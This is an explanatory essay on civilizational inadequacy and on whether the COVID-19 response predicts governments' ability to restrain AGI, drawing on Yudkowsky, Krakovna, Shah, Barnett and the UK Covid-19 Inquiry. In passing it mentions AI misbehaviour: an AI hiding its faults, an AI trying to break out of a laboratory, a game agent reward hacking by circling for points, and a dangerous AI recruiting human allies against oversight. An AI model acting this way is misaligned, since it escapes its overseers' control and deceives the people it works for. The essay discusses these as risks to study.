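# Civilizational inadequacy and the COVID-19 response as evidence about AI coordination

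## What civilizational inadequacy means and what restraining AGI would require

Civilizational inadequacy is the claim that a society's institutions systematically leave large, visible problems unsolved because nobody able to fix them gains by doing so. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the dangers of artificial intelligence, set it out in his 2017 book *Inadequate Equilibria*. He had earlier founded LessWrong, the main forum of the rationalists, a community that produced much of the early writing on AI risk. Between 2020 and 2022, many rationalists and AI researchers watched governments handle COVID-19. They reasoned that governments that had failed against a virus would also fail against artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people.

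*Announcing “Inadequate Equilibria”*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), says the book "isn't about AI". MIRI is the nonprofit where Yudkowsky works on alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its makers intend. MIRI still ranked the book among its most important nontechnical publications because it explains the background models MIRI uses to judge whether a strategy is promising. For example, whether a strategy that relies on governments looks promising depends on what one thinks governments can do.

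### Inadequate systems and exploitable ones

Yudkowsky starts from financial markets. The price of a heavily traded share is efficient in the sense that nobody with public information can predict the average direction of its next move. Anyone who could would trade on that knowledge, and the trading would remove the error. By contrast, an outsider may correctly see that houses in some town cost too much, but he cannot borrow a house and sell it, as investors do to profit from an overpriced share, so the price stays wrong. Yudkowsky calls a market like this inexploitable, meaning that people can see its errors but cannot make money from them.

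Adequacy is a separate property, the rate at which a system turns its resources into what people want. Measuring it always takes two units, such as lives saved and dollars spent. A health system is inadequate at saving 10,000 lives for $100,000 if there is an obvious, unused way to do so, and adequate at that rate otherwise.

In the book's toy model, such an opportunity goes untaken because researchers compete for citations and funders compete for prestige, while the project would save a great many lives but bring little of either. A single selfless researcher would fix this if the funders were selfless too. When both groups have other goals, a selfless member of either group can't find a partner in the other. Everyone in the system is working hard, and there are no spare resources to support an outsider with a better idea.

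So inadequate systems also tend to be inexploitable, at least for money or fame. Yudkowsky found an exception at home, where his wife had severe winter depression that a standard light box did not relieve. He searched for studies of much stronger light, found none, and hung about 130 LED bulbs in their home, after which her symptoms mostly went away. One patient is weak evidence about light therapy, but the case shows the difference between inadequacy and exploitability. He could use the gap in medicine to help one person, but he had no way to get rich from it or change what doctors prescribe. An observer who spots a government's mistake is usually worse off, since he cannot correct it even for his own household.

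### Three causes of failure

The book's main example is the intravenous formula given to infants who cannot digest food. For decades, the fat in the American formula came from soybean oil. Yudkowsky quotes a trial in babies who already had liver damage. Of the 49 who received soybean oil, 12 died and 6 needed a liver transplant; of the 42 who received fish oil, 3 died and 1 needed a transplant. In 2012, only one American hospital could supply the fish-oil version, and the law forbade selling it across state lines.

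One cause of such failures is that decision-makers do not gain from deciding well. A larger trial might have settled the matter, but it would have been expensive. Neither the scientists who could have run it nor the funders who could have paid for it had much to gain, because scientific journals give the credit to whoever discovers an effect and very little to whoever confirms it.

Decision-makers may also be unable to tell whether they can trust what an expert tells them. Economists illustrate this problem with used cars, where honest and dishonest sellers both say the car runs well, so the buyer learns nothing from the claim. Similarly, a doctor who warns about soybean oil competes with hundreds of other people raising alarms, some of them mistaken. A legislator who knows no biochemistry has no good way to tell that the doctor's warning is real.

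The cause Yudkowsky stresses most is a bad equilibrium that nobody can escape by acting alone. In a Nash equilibrium, each person's choice is the best available given what everyone else is choosing. For example, universities hire people who publish in prestigious journals, so scientists send their best work there, and the journals stay prestigious. A university that ignored prestige would end up with weaker candidates, and a young scientist who ignored it would not find a job. They might all prefer a different arrangement and still never reach it.

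Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, praised the book in *Review of “Inadequate Equilibria,” by Eliezer Yudkowsky* but doubted how often its incentive-based explanations are needed. He estimated that in about two-thirds of his own fights with bureaucracies, he could trace the problem to one identifiable person who could have solved it without making anyone worse off and chose not to. Institutions with the same incentives should fail in the same way everywhere if incentives cause the failures, but if individuals cause them, results should vary a good deal with who holds the post, and one can't infer the next government's performance from the last one's.

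Inadequacy can also end. Yudkowsky's stock example used to be infections from central lines, the tubes that hospitals place in large veins. These infections killed 60,000 American patients a year, and a five-item checklist cut infections by half or more. He stopped using the example in 2015, when he found that hospitals were adopting such precautions, though scandalously late, and that infections had fallen by 43%. He also warned readers against a lazy version of his method, "Find one thing to deride, conclude inadequacy". That warning applies to the COVID-19 response, since anybody can find one thing to deride in a pandemic.

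### The Bank of Japan dispute

*Inadequacy and Modesty*, the book's first chapter, presents monetary policy as an example of the method working (Yudkowsky, 2017). Yudkowsky recalls telling a friend that Japan's central bank was creating far too little money. The friend asked how a non-economist could claim to know. Yudkowsky answered that he had read economists who disagreed with the bank, chiefly the blogger Scott Sumner, and found them convincing, and that nothing in the bank's incentives guaranteed it would be right. Its governors earn no bonus when the economy grows. Investors who know better can price the mistake into Japanese shares, but they cannot increase the money supply themselves.

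In 2013, under a new governor, Haruhiko Kuroda, the bank changed course and set out to double the money supply. Yudkowsky reports that real economic growth of 2.3% followed immediately, after a trend of falling output, and he estimates that the old policy cost trillions of dollars.

That account stood for more than five years, and Aaronson's review repeated the episode as fact. In *Noting an error in Inadequate Equilibria*, the AI researcher Matthew Barnett (2023) used official data to show that Japan's real output had not been falling before 2013, apart from the drop in the global financial crisis. It grew by about 2.0% in 2013, and he could see no clear change in the trend afterwards. The bank did not reach its target of 2% inflation until 2022. Barnett objected that the book presented a dramatic confirmation that does not appear in the data, though he did not think that printing money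 had been a mistake.

The bank's officials have since described the period in much the same terms. Himino, a deputy governor, said in the speech *Japan's Economy and Monetary Policy* (2025) that prices stopped falling after 2013 but the bank missed its inflation target, and that real output had grown steadily since about 2004 except in the financial crisis and the pandemic. The bank's own studies do find some benefit. The Reuters journalist Leika Kihara reported their estimate that the stimulus raised the level of output by 1.3% to 1.8% on average, and Bloomberg's *Japan Stimulus Staved Off Years of Deflation, BOJ Study Says* (2024) put the effect on inflation at up to 0.7 percentage points. Japan's economy was worth very roughly five trillion dollars a year, so the gain in output is about $65 billion to $90 billion a year, or $0.7 trillion to $1 trillion over the eleven years of the policy.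 That is a large sum, but it is less than "trillions" and far too small to stand out on a graph of growth. The estimate also comes from the bank's evaluation of its own policy.

A defender can fairly reply that the bank never created enough money to hit its target, so the remedy Yudkowsky favoured was only partly tried and his estimate of the loss remains untested. But an untested claim falls well short of the vindication in the book. Sumner himself still thinks the new policy helped and that "trillions" was excessive.

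The account of incentives still holds, because it never depended on the Japan example and central bankers are still not paid by results. The problems with the example do weaken the claim that a careful reader of blogs can tell, without much self-doubt, which experts are right and how badly the institution is failing. Yudkowsky seems to have picked the right side of an argument among economists, then misjudged the size of the error and misread the evidence that he thought had proved him right. People who judged health agencies from the outside in 2020 were using the same skill, so their numbers are worth checking too.

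### The fire alarm essay

Yudkowsky applied this pessimism to AI in the same month that he began to publish the book. *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) opens with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Latané and Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling out a questionnaire. Students reacted 75% of the time when they were alone, but only 10% of the time when they sat with two actors who pretended not to care. Yudkowsky thinks people in this situation are held back more by fear of looking foolish than by doubt that there is a fire. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but it works because everyone hears it and knows that everyone else hears it, which makes it socially safe to leave.

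Yudkowsky argues that there will be signs that AGI is approaching but no clear alarm. Experts tend to judge how far off a breakthrough is by how hard the problem feels with current tools, and it keeps feeling hard until shortly before it is solved. In 1901, two years before the Wright brothers flew, Wilbur told Orville that powered flight was fifty years away. In 1939, Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he produced one. AI researchers showed little sign of having better models. In a survey that Yudkowsky cites, they gave even odds that machines would be able to do every occupation within 121 years, while colleagues asked a slightly different question, about every task, said 44. People also tend to respond to each new success by deciding that the task must have been easier than it looked, as they did after a computer beat the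 world chess champion in 1997.

The essay's harshest claim is what Yudkowsky calls the law of continued failure. He says a country foolish enough to protect every bank account with the same kind of nine-digit number will not start acting sensibly after thieves steal a hundred million of those numbers. A country able to learn from that shock, he argues, would have been able to avoid the mistake. MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) advertised the essay with its closing lines, which predict that people who wait for certainty will act too late in the best case, and in the average case not until "after it's essentially over".

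These are two separate predictions, and the missing alarm is better supported because it rests on a decent amount of history. For the law of continued failure, Yudkowsky offers the passwords and his experience with MIRI's donors, among whom those who planned to give "next year" were often still planning it a year later. The law also fits poorly with his own book. If officials fail because they have nothing to gain from success, a disaster that threatens their jobs should change their behavior, if late and clumsily. We should expect the failure to continue regardless only if it comes from a lack of ability. COVID-19 is mainly evidence about this second prediction, since there were plenty of alarms by March 2020.

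### What AI coordination would ask of governments

AI coordination means that governments or developers agree to slow, limit or stop the building of dangerous AI, and keep to that agreement. It would require governments to act before the harm occurs. Most safety laws are passed after people have died, but if the worst fears about AGI are right, a disaster large enough to persuade everyone would leave no one alive to pass laws. Governments would also have to act against profit, because companies want to sell these systems and customers, armies and tax authorities want to have them. Restraint would cause immediate losses for people who have lobbyists to oppose it.

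Countries would also have to restrain AGI development together with their rivals. Suppose that a country that races while its rival holds back gains an advantage worth *g*, but adds *p* to the probability of a catastrophe that would do it harm *L*. It does better by racing whenever *g* is greater than *p* × *L*. If officials on both sides think *p* is close to zero, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. An agreement to hold back will then last only as long as somebody can verify and enforce it. If both sides think *p* is large, joint restraint becomes stable, because neither wants to break it. But joint racing can be stable too, because a country that stops while its rival keeps racing gives up the advantage and removes only part of the danger.

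Much therefore depends on whether officials come to believe in a value of *p* that no event has yet demonstrated, which is again the problem of untrusted knowledge. A pandemic is the easier test in this respect, because a government that stocked up on COVID tests in January 2020 protected its own citizens whatever its neighbours did.

How hard all this would be depends on the speed of takeoff, the period in which AI grows powerful. A slow takeoff would last years and have visible effects along the way, while a fast one would last days to months and give little warning. Barnett, who expects a gradual transition, argues that no single AI release would then have to be perfectly aligned, because developers can watch a system misbehave and fix the next version, as they did after Microsoft's Bing chatbot, Sydney, behaved erratically in 2023. This is a good argument about visible faults that companies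 have commercial reasons to fix. It is less reassuring about an AI that hides its faults, or about a danger that only a government could remove by forbidding something profitable.

A slow takeoff also leaves time for warning shots, which are harmful events that fall short of the worst outcome but show that a larger danger is real. The explainer *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* distinguishes these from fire alarms with two examples. An AI that tried to break out of a laboratory would be a warning shot. An AI that won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad would be a fire alarm if people had agreed beforehand that general human-level reasoning would soon follow. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in 2025, but people had made no such agreement.

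The computer scientist Oren Etzioni proposed a list of "canaries", achievements that would indicate that human-level AI was getting close. A reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, *New article from Oren Etzioni*, objected that the plan works only if there is ample time between these achievements and the arrival of AGI. Warning shots, too, help only if they come early enough, people agree on what they mean, and governments then act. The pandemic is most useful as evidence about the last of these conditions.

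### Timeline of the pandemic

On 31 December 2019 the World Health Organization (WHO) learned of a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan, China. Chinese scientists published the genome of the new virus on 11 January 2020, and China locked down Wuhan on 23 January. The WHO declared an international emergency on 30 January. Italy announced a national lockdown on 9 March, the WHO called the outbreak a pandemic on 11 March, and Britain ordered its people to stay at home on 23 March. Britain authorised the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine on 2 December 2020, and the United States did so on 11 December. The WHO named Omicron a variant of concern on 26 November 2021 and ended the international emergency on 5 May 2023.

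## How alignment researchers read the pandemic as a preview of AGI policy

People who worry about AI generally consider a slow takeoff safer than a fast one, as the forum post *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* notes. In the spring of 2020 Victoria Krakovna, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, used the pandemic to question this view in *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff*. She labelled the short post "fairly speculative", but she and her commenters soon made many of the points that appear in later arguments about COVID-19 and AI.

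### Krakovna's argument

Krakovna took her definition of slow takeoff from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who calls takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. The world economy now grows by about 3% a year, which doubles it in about 23 years. Doubling in four years would require growth of about 19% a year. A "slow" takeoff would therefore be the fastest economic change in history, and is slow only in the sense that people would live through several years of it before growth became even faster.

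In the years before AGI, society should be able to learn from its experience with weaker AI, act on warning signs and agree in time that it has a serious problem. Krakovna argued that the pandemic offered the same opportunities and most of the world's institutions wasted them.

Governments learned some useful things from earlier epidemics such as SARS, a related coronavirus disease that spread from China in 2002 and 2003, but failed to apply them to a virus that behaved differently. Isolating visibly sick people had stopped SARS but was not enough to stop COVID-19, which people without symptoms could also spread. (Krakovna also lists higher virulence as a difference, but SARS was much deadlier and killed about a tenth of its known patients.) Krakovna expects similar trouble with general AI, which may differ from weaker systems in the same respects that made earlier precautions work. But Taiwan,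 which had suffered badly from SARS, did far better in 2020 than most of Europe, so governments can evidently learn from their own experience.

Western governments had at least a month's warning as the epidemic spread in China, and experts had told them for years to expect something like it. Most did not use the time to stock up on protective equipment or expand testing. Krakovna was troubled by how cheap these precautions were and how widely people already recognised the risk. If governments won't buy masks against a well-understood danger, they seem unlikely to do better against one that is harder to picture.

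Agreement that the virus was dangerous also came late. People were still calling it "just like the flu" in March 2020, so a government that wanted to respond in time had to act before consensus and risk looking hysterical. Krakovna found it ironic that those who dismissed the danger looked like prudent sceptics while those who wanted early action seemed to be panicking. With AI, people could also keep dismissing each new success indefinitely, as they once did with computer chess. She therefore expected Yudkowsky's claim that AGI has no fire alarm to hold even in a slow takeoff.

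She concluded that slow takeoff might not be much safer than fast takeoff unless more competent institutions are in place by the time general AI arrives. She allowed that the upheaval might replace bad institutions with better ones, but said it might also destroy the old ones faster than anyone could build new ones. Many people who later drew lessons from the pandemic made the much stronger claim that coordination is close to hopeless.

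Krakovna returned to the post after the Omicron variant appeared in late 2021 and mostly stood by it. Britain had delayed locking down against the earlier Alpha variant because politicians did not want to "cancel Christmas", although it was well known by then that early lockdowns work much better. Canada and Britain had banned travel to keep out Omicron when it was already spreading inside their borders. She thought the possibility that the virus came from a laboratory should have been a warning about gain-of-function research, which gives a pathogen new or stronger properties, but she knew of no significant new effort to ban it. People had taken a long time to agree about masks and airborne spread, and cleaners in many buildings she visited were still disinfecting surfaces.

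She did note that governments generally seemed to have reacted faster to Omicron than to the original virus, which gave her some hope that institutions get better at heeding warnings with practice, at least when the new warning resembles an old one. If so, governments might learn from limited AI disasters how to handle larger ones. But her own example of the travel bans shows that the improvement was small, because some of the measures governments took more quickly were useless.

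### The objections of Shah and Barnett

Rohin Shah, an AI researcher, summarised the post in the June 2020 issue of his Alignment Newsletter and briefly explained why he doubted the parallel. He explained his reasons more fully in a comment under the post.

One of them was time. Most institutions took about two months to act, from mid-January to mid-March 2020. That was too slow for a virus whose cases could double in a few days, but Shah expected decision-makers to have several years in a slow takeoff. He acknowledged a weakness in this argument, which is that the virus put governments into a crisis mode in which they made decisions quickly, and AI may never do so. Warning signs from AI may also lead governments to act on something other than the risk of extinction.

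In a reply to another critic, Krakovna said that the response in 2020 was the best guide to a takeoff lasting some months, and that readiness before 2020 was the best guide to a slow one. Governments had had seventeen years since SARS to prepare, and most still entered the pandemic short of masks. This is the strongest evidence in her post because it concerns what governments do with plenty of time and no emergency, and Shah's extra years would help only if someone used them.

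Shah also argued that alignment aims to prevent a disaster, while pandemic response aims to mitigate one. Developers hope to learn from the failures of weak AI systems and so avoid deploying a dangerous one. He would be pessimistic too if the plan were to wait for a powerful system to go wrong and then mobilise governments against it. In his view, a fair comparison would be with what governments should have done about an unknown future pandemic before COVID-19, given what they knew then, and he was not sure they had done badly by that standard. Krakovna replied that governments can prevent pandemics by reducing contact with wild animals and making laboratories safer. Shah agreed that this would make pandemics rarer but did not think anyone could rule them out with current technology.

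He is right that prevention is a different task, but the difference may not support the optimists' case. Prevention requires officials to spend money or give something up while nothing is visibly wrong, and in 2020 most governments didn't act until there was an emergency.

Prevention also depends on people recognising a small failure as an example of a large problem. Another commenter told Shah that if we can only solve problems after we have met them, we should expect disaster by default. Shah answered that this depends on what counts as having met a problem. In a boat-racing video game, an AI trained to maximise its score learned to go round in circles collecting turbo boosts and never finished the race. A developer who treats this as a bug in one level of one game will learn very little from fixing it, but if he treats it as a case of an AI system doing something its makers did not want,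 a real fix would be a solution to alignment. Krakovna's complaint about SARS amounts to saying that governments described the problem too narrowly, preparing for SARS when they should have prepared for respiratory viruses.

Shah's remaining objection to the parallel was that COVID-19 had been hard because so much about it was new. In an ordinary epidemic, a country that runs short of masks buys them from a country without the disease, but in 2020 every country ran short at once. He expected the underlying causes of misalignment to stay much the same as AI systems grow stronger. Raemon, who helps run LessWrong, replied that the worst failures had concerned known problems. American regulators had obstructed testing. Hospitals had not begun to reuse protective equipment when they could see the shortage coming, and governments had waited about three weeks to lock down when simple arithmetic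 showed that they needed to act sooner. Some other countries were coping well with the same information. Shah conceded the point and edited his comment to say that novelty does not explain away the failures, but he kept his points about time and prevention.

He conceded an important point there. The failures were at familiar tasks, which makes them much better evidence of civilizational inadequacy than failures at new and difficult tasks, from which we could infer little about institutions in general.

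Shah then used the pessimists' own method of extrapolation against them. Humanity had kept deaths from COVID-19 to a fraction of what they could have been, so anyone who simply projects the pandemic onto AI should expect a fairly bad outcome but not extinction. He did not accept this reasoning himself, but offered it to those who add up civilisation's failures and predict another one.

A later LessWrong post, *How humanity would respond to slow takeoff*, reviewed the whole pandemic and did accept it. The post recommends betting on the median outcome, which means neither a ban on AGI nor the worst case, and concludes that rationalists almost certainly worry too much. Someone replied by asking what happens if humanity dies in the median outcome too. A mediocre response to a virus still prevents some deaths, because every avoided infection helps, but if a single uncontrolled AGI could kill everyone,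 a mediocre response might achieve no more than none at all. Sammy Martin's *Coronavirus as a test-run for X-risks* (2020) argues more carefully for hope, on the grounds that governments and individuals reacted late but far more strongly than the pessimists had predicted.

Matthew Barnett thought the pandemic resembled a fast AI takeoff rather than the slow one Krakovna had compared it to. The virus was unknown until the beginning of 2020 and then suddenly mattered to everybody, as AI would in a fast takeoff. In a slow takeoff, AI systems would improve gradually all over the world and do a great deal of economically important work before the dangerous period began, and their effects would be as obvious as those of cars. The effects of COVID-19 were less obvious, since it took months of careful data analysis to show that it was worse than seasonal flu. It also mostly killed old people, whose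 deaths he thought the public minds less than it admits.

Another commenter replied that pandemics in general were hardly a surprise after swine flu, bird flu and Ebola. Krakovna agreed, but she also accepted much of Barnett's argument and said she was not very confident in the analogy. She disagreed with him on one point, arguing that people may see clearly what AI does today and still not believe that a far stronger system is coming. If every home had a robot, some owners would take the risks of general AI more seriously, and others would say that their robot had shown no sign of wanting to take over the world. She expected the share of worried people to rise steadily and a consensus to arrive late. That seems a better prediction than a literal reading of "no fire alarm", because a growing minority can sometimes get a law passed without a consensus.

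### How far COVID-19 changed minds

The people who wrote about the pandemic in most detail report that it changed their views only slightly. When a commenter asked Krakovna how much COVID-19 had changed her overall view of AI risk, she called it "a minor update". She found the response mildly surprising, given how competent she already thought institutions were.

Wei Dai, a computer scientist and long-standing contributor to LessWrong, had asked the question. Krakovna had made her pessimism conditional on institutions failing to improve. Dai said that he was "just pessimistic", and had been so before the pandemic, which had only shown him in more detail how coordination was likely to break down. He expected AI risk to become a partisan issue, so that a dangerous AI would easily find human allies to help it block an effective response. Competent institutions would then require deep reforms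 to democratic politics. He argued that political dysfunction is such a well-known problem that people would already have made any easy fixes.

Others gave the pandemic more weight. The LessWrong moderator who picked the post for the site's curated list had found the American response "fairly important" for predicting how the country would deal with AI. One commenter thought that humanity's performance explained why we have never heard from alien civilisations. The commenter pointed out that the typical European country had suffered more than ten times as many deaths per person as the best performers, and argued that a species that can barely manage a civilisation will presumably not manage the next stage. This is a broad conclusion to draw from the first few months of one disease, and by the same figures some governments did about ten times better than others.

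Yudkowsky, by contrast, attributed his grim outlook mainly to "technical difficulties" rather than social ones in a September 2021 conversation with anonymous invitees, published as *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*. He argued that even if a handful of careful projects or major governments coordinated perfectly, somebody else would still build AGI between three months and two years later, unless those governments were willing to start nuclear wars to prevent it. To stop others, the careful projects would need a sufficiently powerful aligned AI, and he did not believe that anyone could align such a system in time.

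The questioner objected that this sounded like a large-scale coordination problem, since humanity could not agree to refrain from building AGI. Yudkowsky replied that he had not considered a humanity with a "collective telepathic hivemind" a possibility. He said the problem was technical relative to any degree of coordination he found remotely plausible.

So he was still not hopeful about governments. He thought worldwide restraint so unlikely that he took its absence as given and looked for the difficulty elsewhere, and a pandemic could hardly lower an estimate that was already near zero. Around the same time, though, he did use COVID-19 as an example of general government failure in a debate with the AI researcher Richard Ngo. He was more hopeful about small groups, and thought that at least some leading people at companies such as DeepMind and Anthropic would rather coordinate than destroy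 the world. He was pessimistic about what would happen once the technology had spread beyond them. He also passed on a reminder from the researcher Andrew Critch that such pessimism can be self-fulfilling, because people who believe coordination is impossible will not attempt it.

Later in the conversation a participant suggested making the public afraid of AGI research. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could steer such a fear, and he imagined officials turning it into a reason to build AGI before other countries did. The participant replied that public dislike of genetically modifying humans had surely slowed that research by more than three months. Yudkowsky answered that the public's reaction had ruled out good uses along with bad ones and driven the work abroad. But someone who wants AGI development to stop does not need the public to distinguish good uses from bad. The example shows that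 governments sometimes hold back a technology because their citizens dislike it. The more serious objection in Yudkowsky's answer is that the work can move to other countries.

### The inference as a set of premises

The full argument from COVID-19 to AGI, as the pessimists use it, needs more premises than its users generally spell out:

1. The pandemic gave governments relevant experience, clear warnings and enough time to act.
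2. Most governments failed to make use of them.
3. They failed because of lasting features of their institutions, such as officials who gain nothing from deciding well.
4. Restraining AGI will depend on the same features and will be at least as difficult.
5. Institutions will not become much better before AGI arrives.
6. Therefore governments will probably fail to restrain AGI.

Few people dispute that most governments did badly in early 2020, and Raemon's examples make it hard to blame the failures on novelty. The claim that lasting features of institutions caused these failures is more doubtful, because the obstructive individuals whom Aaronson blames may have caused many of them. Countries' results varied widely, which fits that explanation but may also reflect lasting differences between their institutions.

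Shah and Barnett mainly dispute the fourth premise. Both expect AI to pose a different kind of test, with more time or clearer evidence. In the same discussion, Shah also said he thought the chance of extinction in a slow takeoff was below 80%, and probably below 50%, because people could coordinate not to build powerful AI if alignment turned out to be impossible. Krakovna left the fifth premise open. Her conclusion holds only if institutions stay as they are, and her later remark about Omicron gives a small reason to think they may change.

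### Updating on one pandemic

Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how much the premises can support. The figures here are only for illustration. Suppose that someone began 2020 believing that there was a 30% chance that governments would restrain AGI when the time came. She also believed that governments able to do this would still fail at a given pandemic task with probability 0.6, since even good governments get a lot wrong, and that governments unable to do it would fail with probability 0.9. She then watches them fail at one such task, and her new probability is

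(0.3 × 0.6) ÷ (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.9) = 0.18 ÷ 0.81 ≈ 22%.

This is a modest change, similar to the "minor update" Krakovna reported. Someone who started at 5% would drop only to 3.4%. A person in Dai's position can therefore think the pandemic response was appalling and still hardly change his mind.

Most of the dispute is about the figure of 0.6. If handling a virus and restraining AGI require different abilities, a government that would restrain AGI is almost as likely as any other to bungle a pandemic. Replacing 0.6 with 0.85 lowers the 30% only to 29%, so the pandemic provides almost no evidence. If COVID-19 was instead an easy version of the same test, a government that would restrain AGI should have passed it. Replacing 0.6 with 0.2 lowers the 30% to 9%.

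The pandemic was arguably the easy version of the AGI policy problem. People understand infection and remember earlier epidemics, and a virus cannot plan against those who fight it. But governments could turn out to care more about AGI, because it might threaten the power of states in a way that COVID-19 did not.

The pessimists cited more than one failure. Each failure multiplies the odds that governments would restrain AGI by 0.6 ÷ 0.9, or two-thirds. Starting from odds of 3 to 7, ten failures reduce the odds to 3/7 × (2/3)¹⁰, or about 0.007, which is a probability below 1%. Anyone who followed the news in 2020 could easily have listed ten failures and come away feeling almost certain that governments would not restrain AGI.

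The multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent, meaning that for a given kind of government, one failure doesn't make the next more likely. Failures within one pandemic are not independent. The same leaders made most of the decisions, within the same few weeks, on the advice of the same agencies. A country without tests can't tell how far the virus has spread, so it locks down late, and its hospitals then run out of masks. Counting the lack of tests, the late lockdown and the mask shortage as separate failures counts the same mistake three times.

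A small model shows how much this matters. Suppose that a government's performance depends entirely on whether its health agency is any good. With a bad agency it fails at each task with probability 0.95, and with a good one with probability 0.25. To keep the overall failure rates at 0.6 and 0.9, the probability of a bad agency must be 50% if governments would restrain AGI and about 93% if they would not. After ten failures the observer can be practically certain that the agency is bad. Her probability that governments would restrain AGI has then fallen from 30% to about 19%, with most of the drop coming after the first failure. Ninety more failures would not change it, so nothing in the pandemic could bring it close to 1%.

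Adding more countries provides less evidence than it would if their responses had been independent, because governments copied one another and took advice from the same World Health Organization. A fair count must also include successes, which people who set out to document inadequacy do not usually look for. On the original figures, a success has probability 0.4 if governments would restrain AGI and 0.1 if they would not, so it multiplies the odds by four and cancels more than three failures.

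### Four questions for each case

The way to learn more is to look at cases that differ from one another, and to compare each with the problem of restraining AGI. A government that fails at something much easier than restraining AGI has given us a good reason for pessimism, and one that succeeds at something comparably hard has given us a good reason for hope. Easy successes and hard failures reveal much less, because we would expect them from good and bad governments alike. Four questions help to sort the cases:

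1. Was the warning clear? Officials who ignore a danger that every expert describes in the same way have less excuse than officials who hear the experts disagree. AI researchers still disagree about how dangerous AGI would be, so AI is a hard case in this respect.

2. Did acting serve the deciders' own interest? A politician may win votes by ending an epidemic, whereas a regulator who approves a test that turns out to be faulty can expect more blame than one who approves it too late. Restraining AGI would go against powerful interests, although leaders who believed in the danger would want to survive it.

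3. Was the task to build something or to refrain? Governments can pay for tests and vaccines, and the firms that make them will lobby for more. Refraining from something creates no such industry, and it usually takes away somebody's income or career. AI coordination is mainly a matter of refraining.

4. How many parties had to agree? Raemon expected that, two years before the decisive moment, several companies would have similar technology, some of them as cautious as New Zealand and Singapore had been with the virus and others unable to slow down. New Zealand's caution protected New Zealanders, but a cautious AI company gets no such protection if a careless one can build the same system a few months later.

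## The warnings of early 2020 and the official advice on masks

People who draw pessimistic lessons from COVID-19 often say that governments ignored clear warnings from experts, which is mostly true of warnings about how dangerous the virus was. On masks, though, the official experts were wrong or divided for months, and governments erred by following their advice.

### January to mid-March 2020

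Experts had described the danger before anyone had heard of the virus. In 2019 Anthony Fauci, then head of the US government's institute for infectious diseases, said he worried most about a new respiratory virus that people could pass on before they felt sick enough to stay in bed. A Johns Hopkins University report from the same year warned about viruses that cause mild infections, since people carry on as usual and infect others, and gave coronaviruses as an example. The computer scientist Boaz Barak collected these statements in *Experts shmexperts* (2020), on the blog Windows on Theory, to answer people who said the pandemic had surprised experts.

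Thailand reported the first case outside China on 13 January, and China confirmed on 20 January that the virus passed from person to person. Two days later the WHO said there was some evidence of this, according to Lowry (2021). On 25 January epidemiologists at Imperial College London estimated the reproduction number, the average number of people each infected person infects, at 2.6. An epidemic shrinks only when this number is below 1, so stopping the virus would mean preventing more than 62% of infections (1 − 1/2.6). China had locked down Wuhan on 23 January to stop the virus from spreading.

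On 31 January, the day after the WHO declared an international emergency, Britain confirmed its first two cases and the United States restricted travel from China. The world had about 10,000 confirmed cases and 213 deaths.

*Vastly underestimated* (Gale, 2020) reported on 10 February that modellers at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine thought the virus might infect at least 500,000 people in Wuhan before the outbreak peaked, most of whom would not know it. An official could infer both that the virus was spreading far beyond the cases doctors had counted and that it was killing a smaller share of infected people than those counts suggested. By 21 February there were outbreaks in Iran and Italy. On 25 February Nancy Messonnier, a senior official at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main American public health agency, said that spread within the United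 States was a question of when rather than if, and that the disruption to daily life might be severe.

Neither the American nor the British government made much use of these weeks. The White House had a 69-page playbook for the early stages of a pandemic but, as Barak complained, did not follow it. The United States had so few tests that officials could not tell how far the virus had spread. On 6 March President Trump said that the problem "came out of nowhere". He declared a national emergency a week later, and on 16 March he asked Americans to avoid groups of more than ten people.

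Britain announced its first death on 5 March and kept to a plan of slowing the virus. By 13 March it was clear that there were several times more cases than officials had estimated, and that the plan could overwhelm the hospitals. The government advised people to avoid social contact on 16 March and ordered them to stay at home a week later.

### The UK Covid-19 Inquiry

The fullest official account of how a government lost these weeks comes from the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, which is chaired by the former judge Heather Hallett and can compel evidence. Its *Module 1 report* (2024) concluded that the UK was ill prepared for any catastrophic emergency, although in 2019 it was widely believed, at home and abroad, to be among the best prepared countries in the world. Officials had planned for influenza. Their only pandemic strategy dated from 2011, and the government virtually abandoned it when COVID-19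 arrived. The country also had no system for testing and tracing that could expand quickly.

Part of Hallett's explanation fits Yudkowsky's account of incentives. Preparing for a pandemic costs money now and may prove unnecessary, so politicians are tempted to spend the money on more immediate problems. But she also found that ministers heard too narrow a range of scientific opinion and did not challenge it enough, and that groupthink often weakened the advice. Better incentives would help less with these failures, because advisers who sincerely believe a plan is sound will keep recommending it whatever they stand to gain.

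The second report, on decisions during the pandemic, came out in November 2025. In her statement on the *Module 2 Report*, Hallett summed up the response of the UK, Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish governments as "too little, too late", and called February 2020 "a lost month". All four knew that in the reasonable worst case the virus would infect up to 80% of the population, but officials were also telling ministers that the country could cope. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* blames these misleading assurances from the Department of Health and Social Care, along with a lack of tests that left ministers unaware of how far the virus had already spread.

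By the autumn, ministers no longer had the excuse they had in February, that the situation was new. Scientists had predicted a second wave since early in the pandemic, and by September the country had far better data and many more tests. The UK government still did not impose a short lockdown in September or early October. Hallett thinks one might have shortened or even prevented the longer lockdown in November, and she calls the repetition of earlier failings "inexcusable". For the pessimists this is better evidence than February, because ministers now had recent experience and explicit advice. Ministers had improved by spring 2021, when the Delta variant arrived and all four governments delayed reopening so that more people could get vaccinated first.

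In *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025), the UK Covid-19 Inquiry announced an estimate that about 23,000 fewer people would have died in England by 1 July, a reduction of 48%, if lockdown had begun on 16 March, a week earlier than it did. This finding drew the most attention. The percentage comes from modelling that Neil Ferguson of Imperial College presented in evidence.

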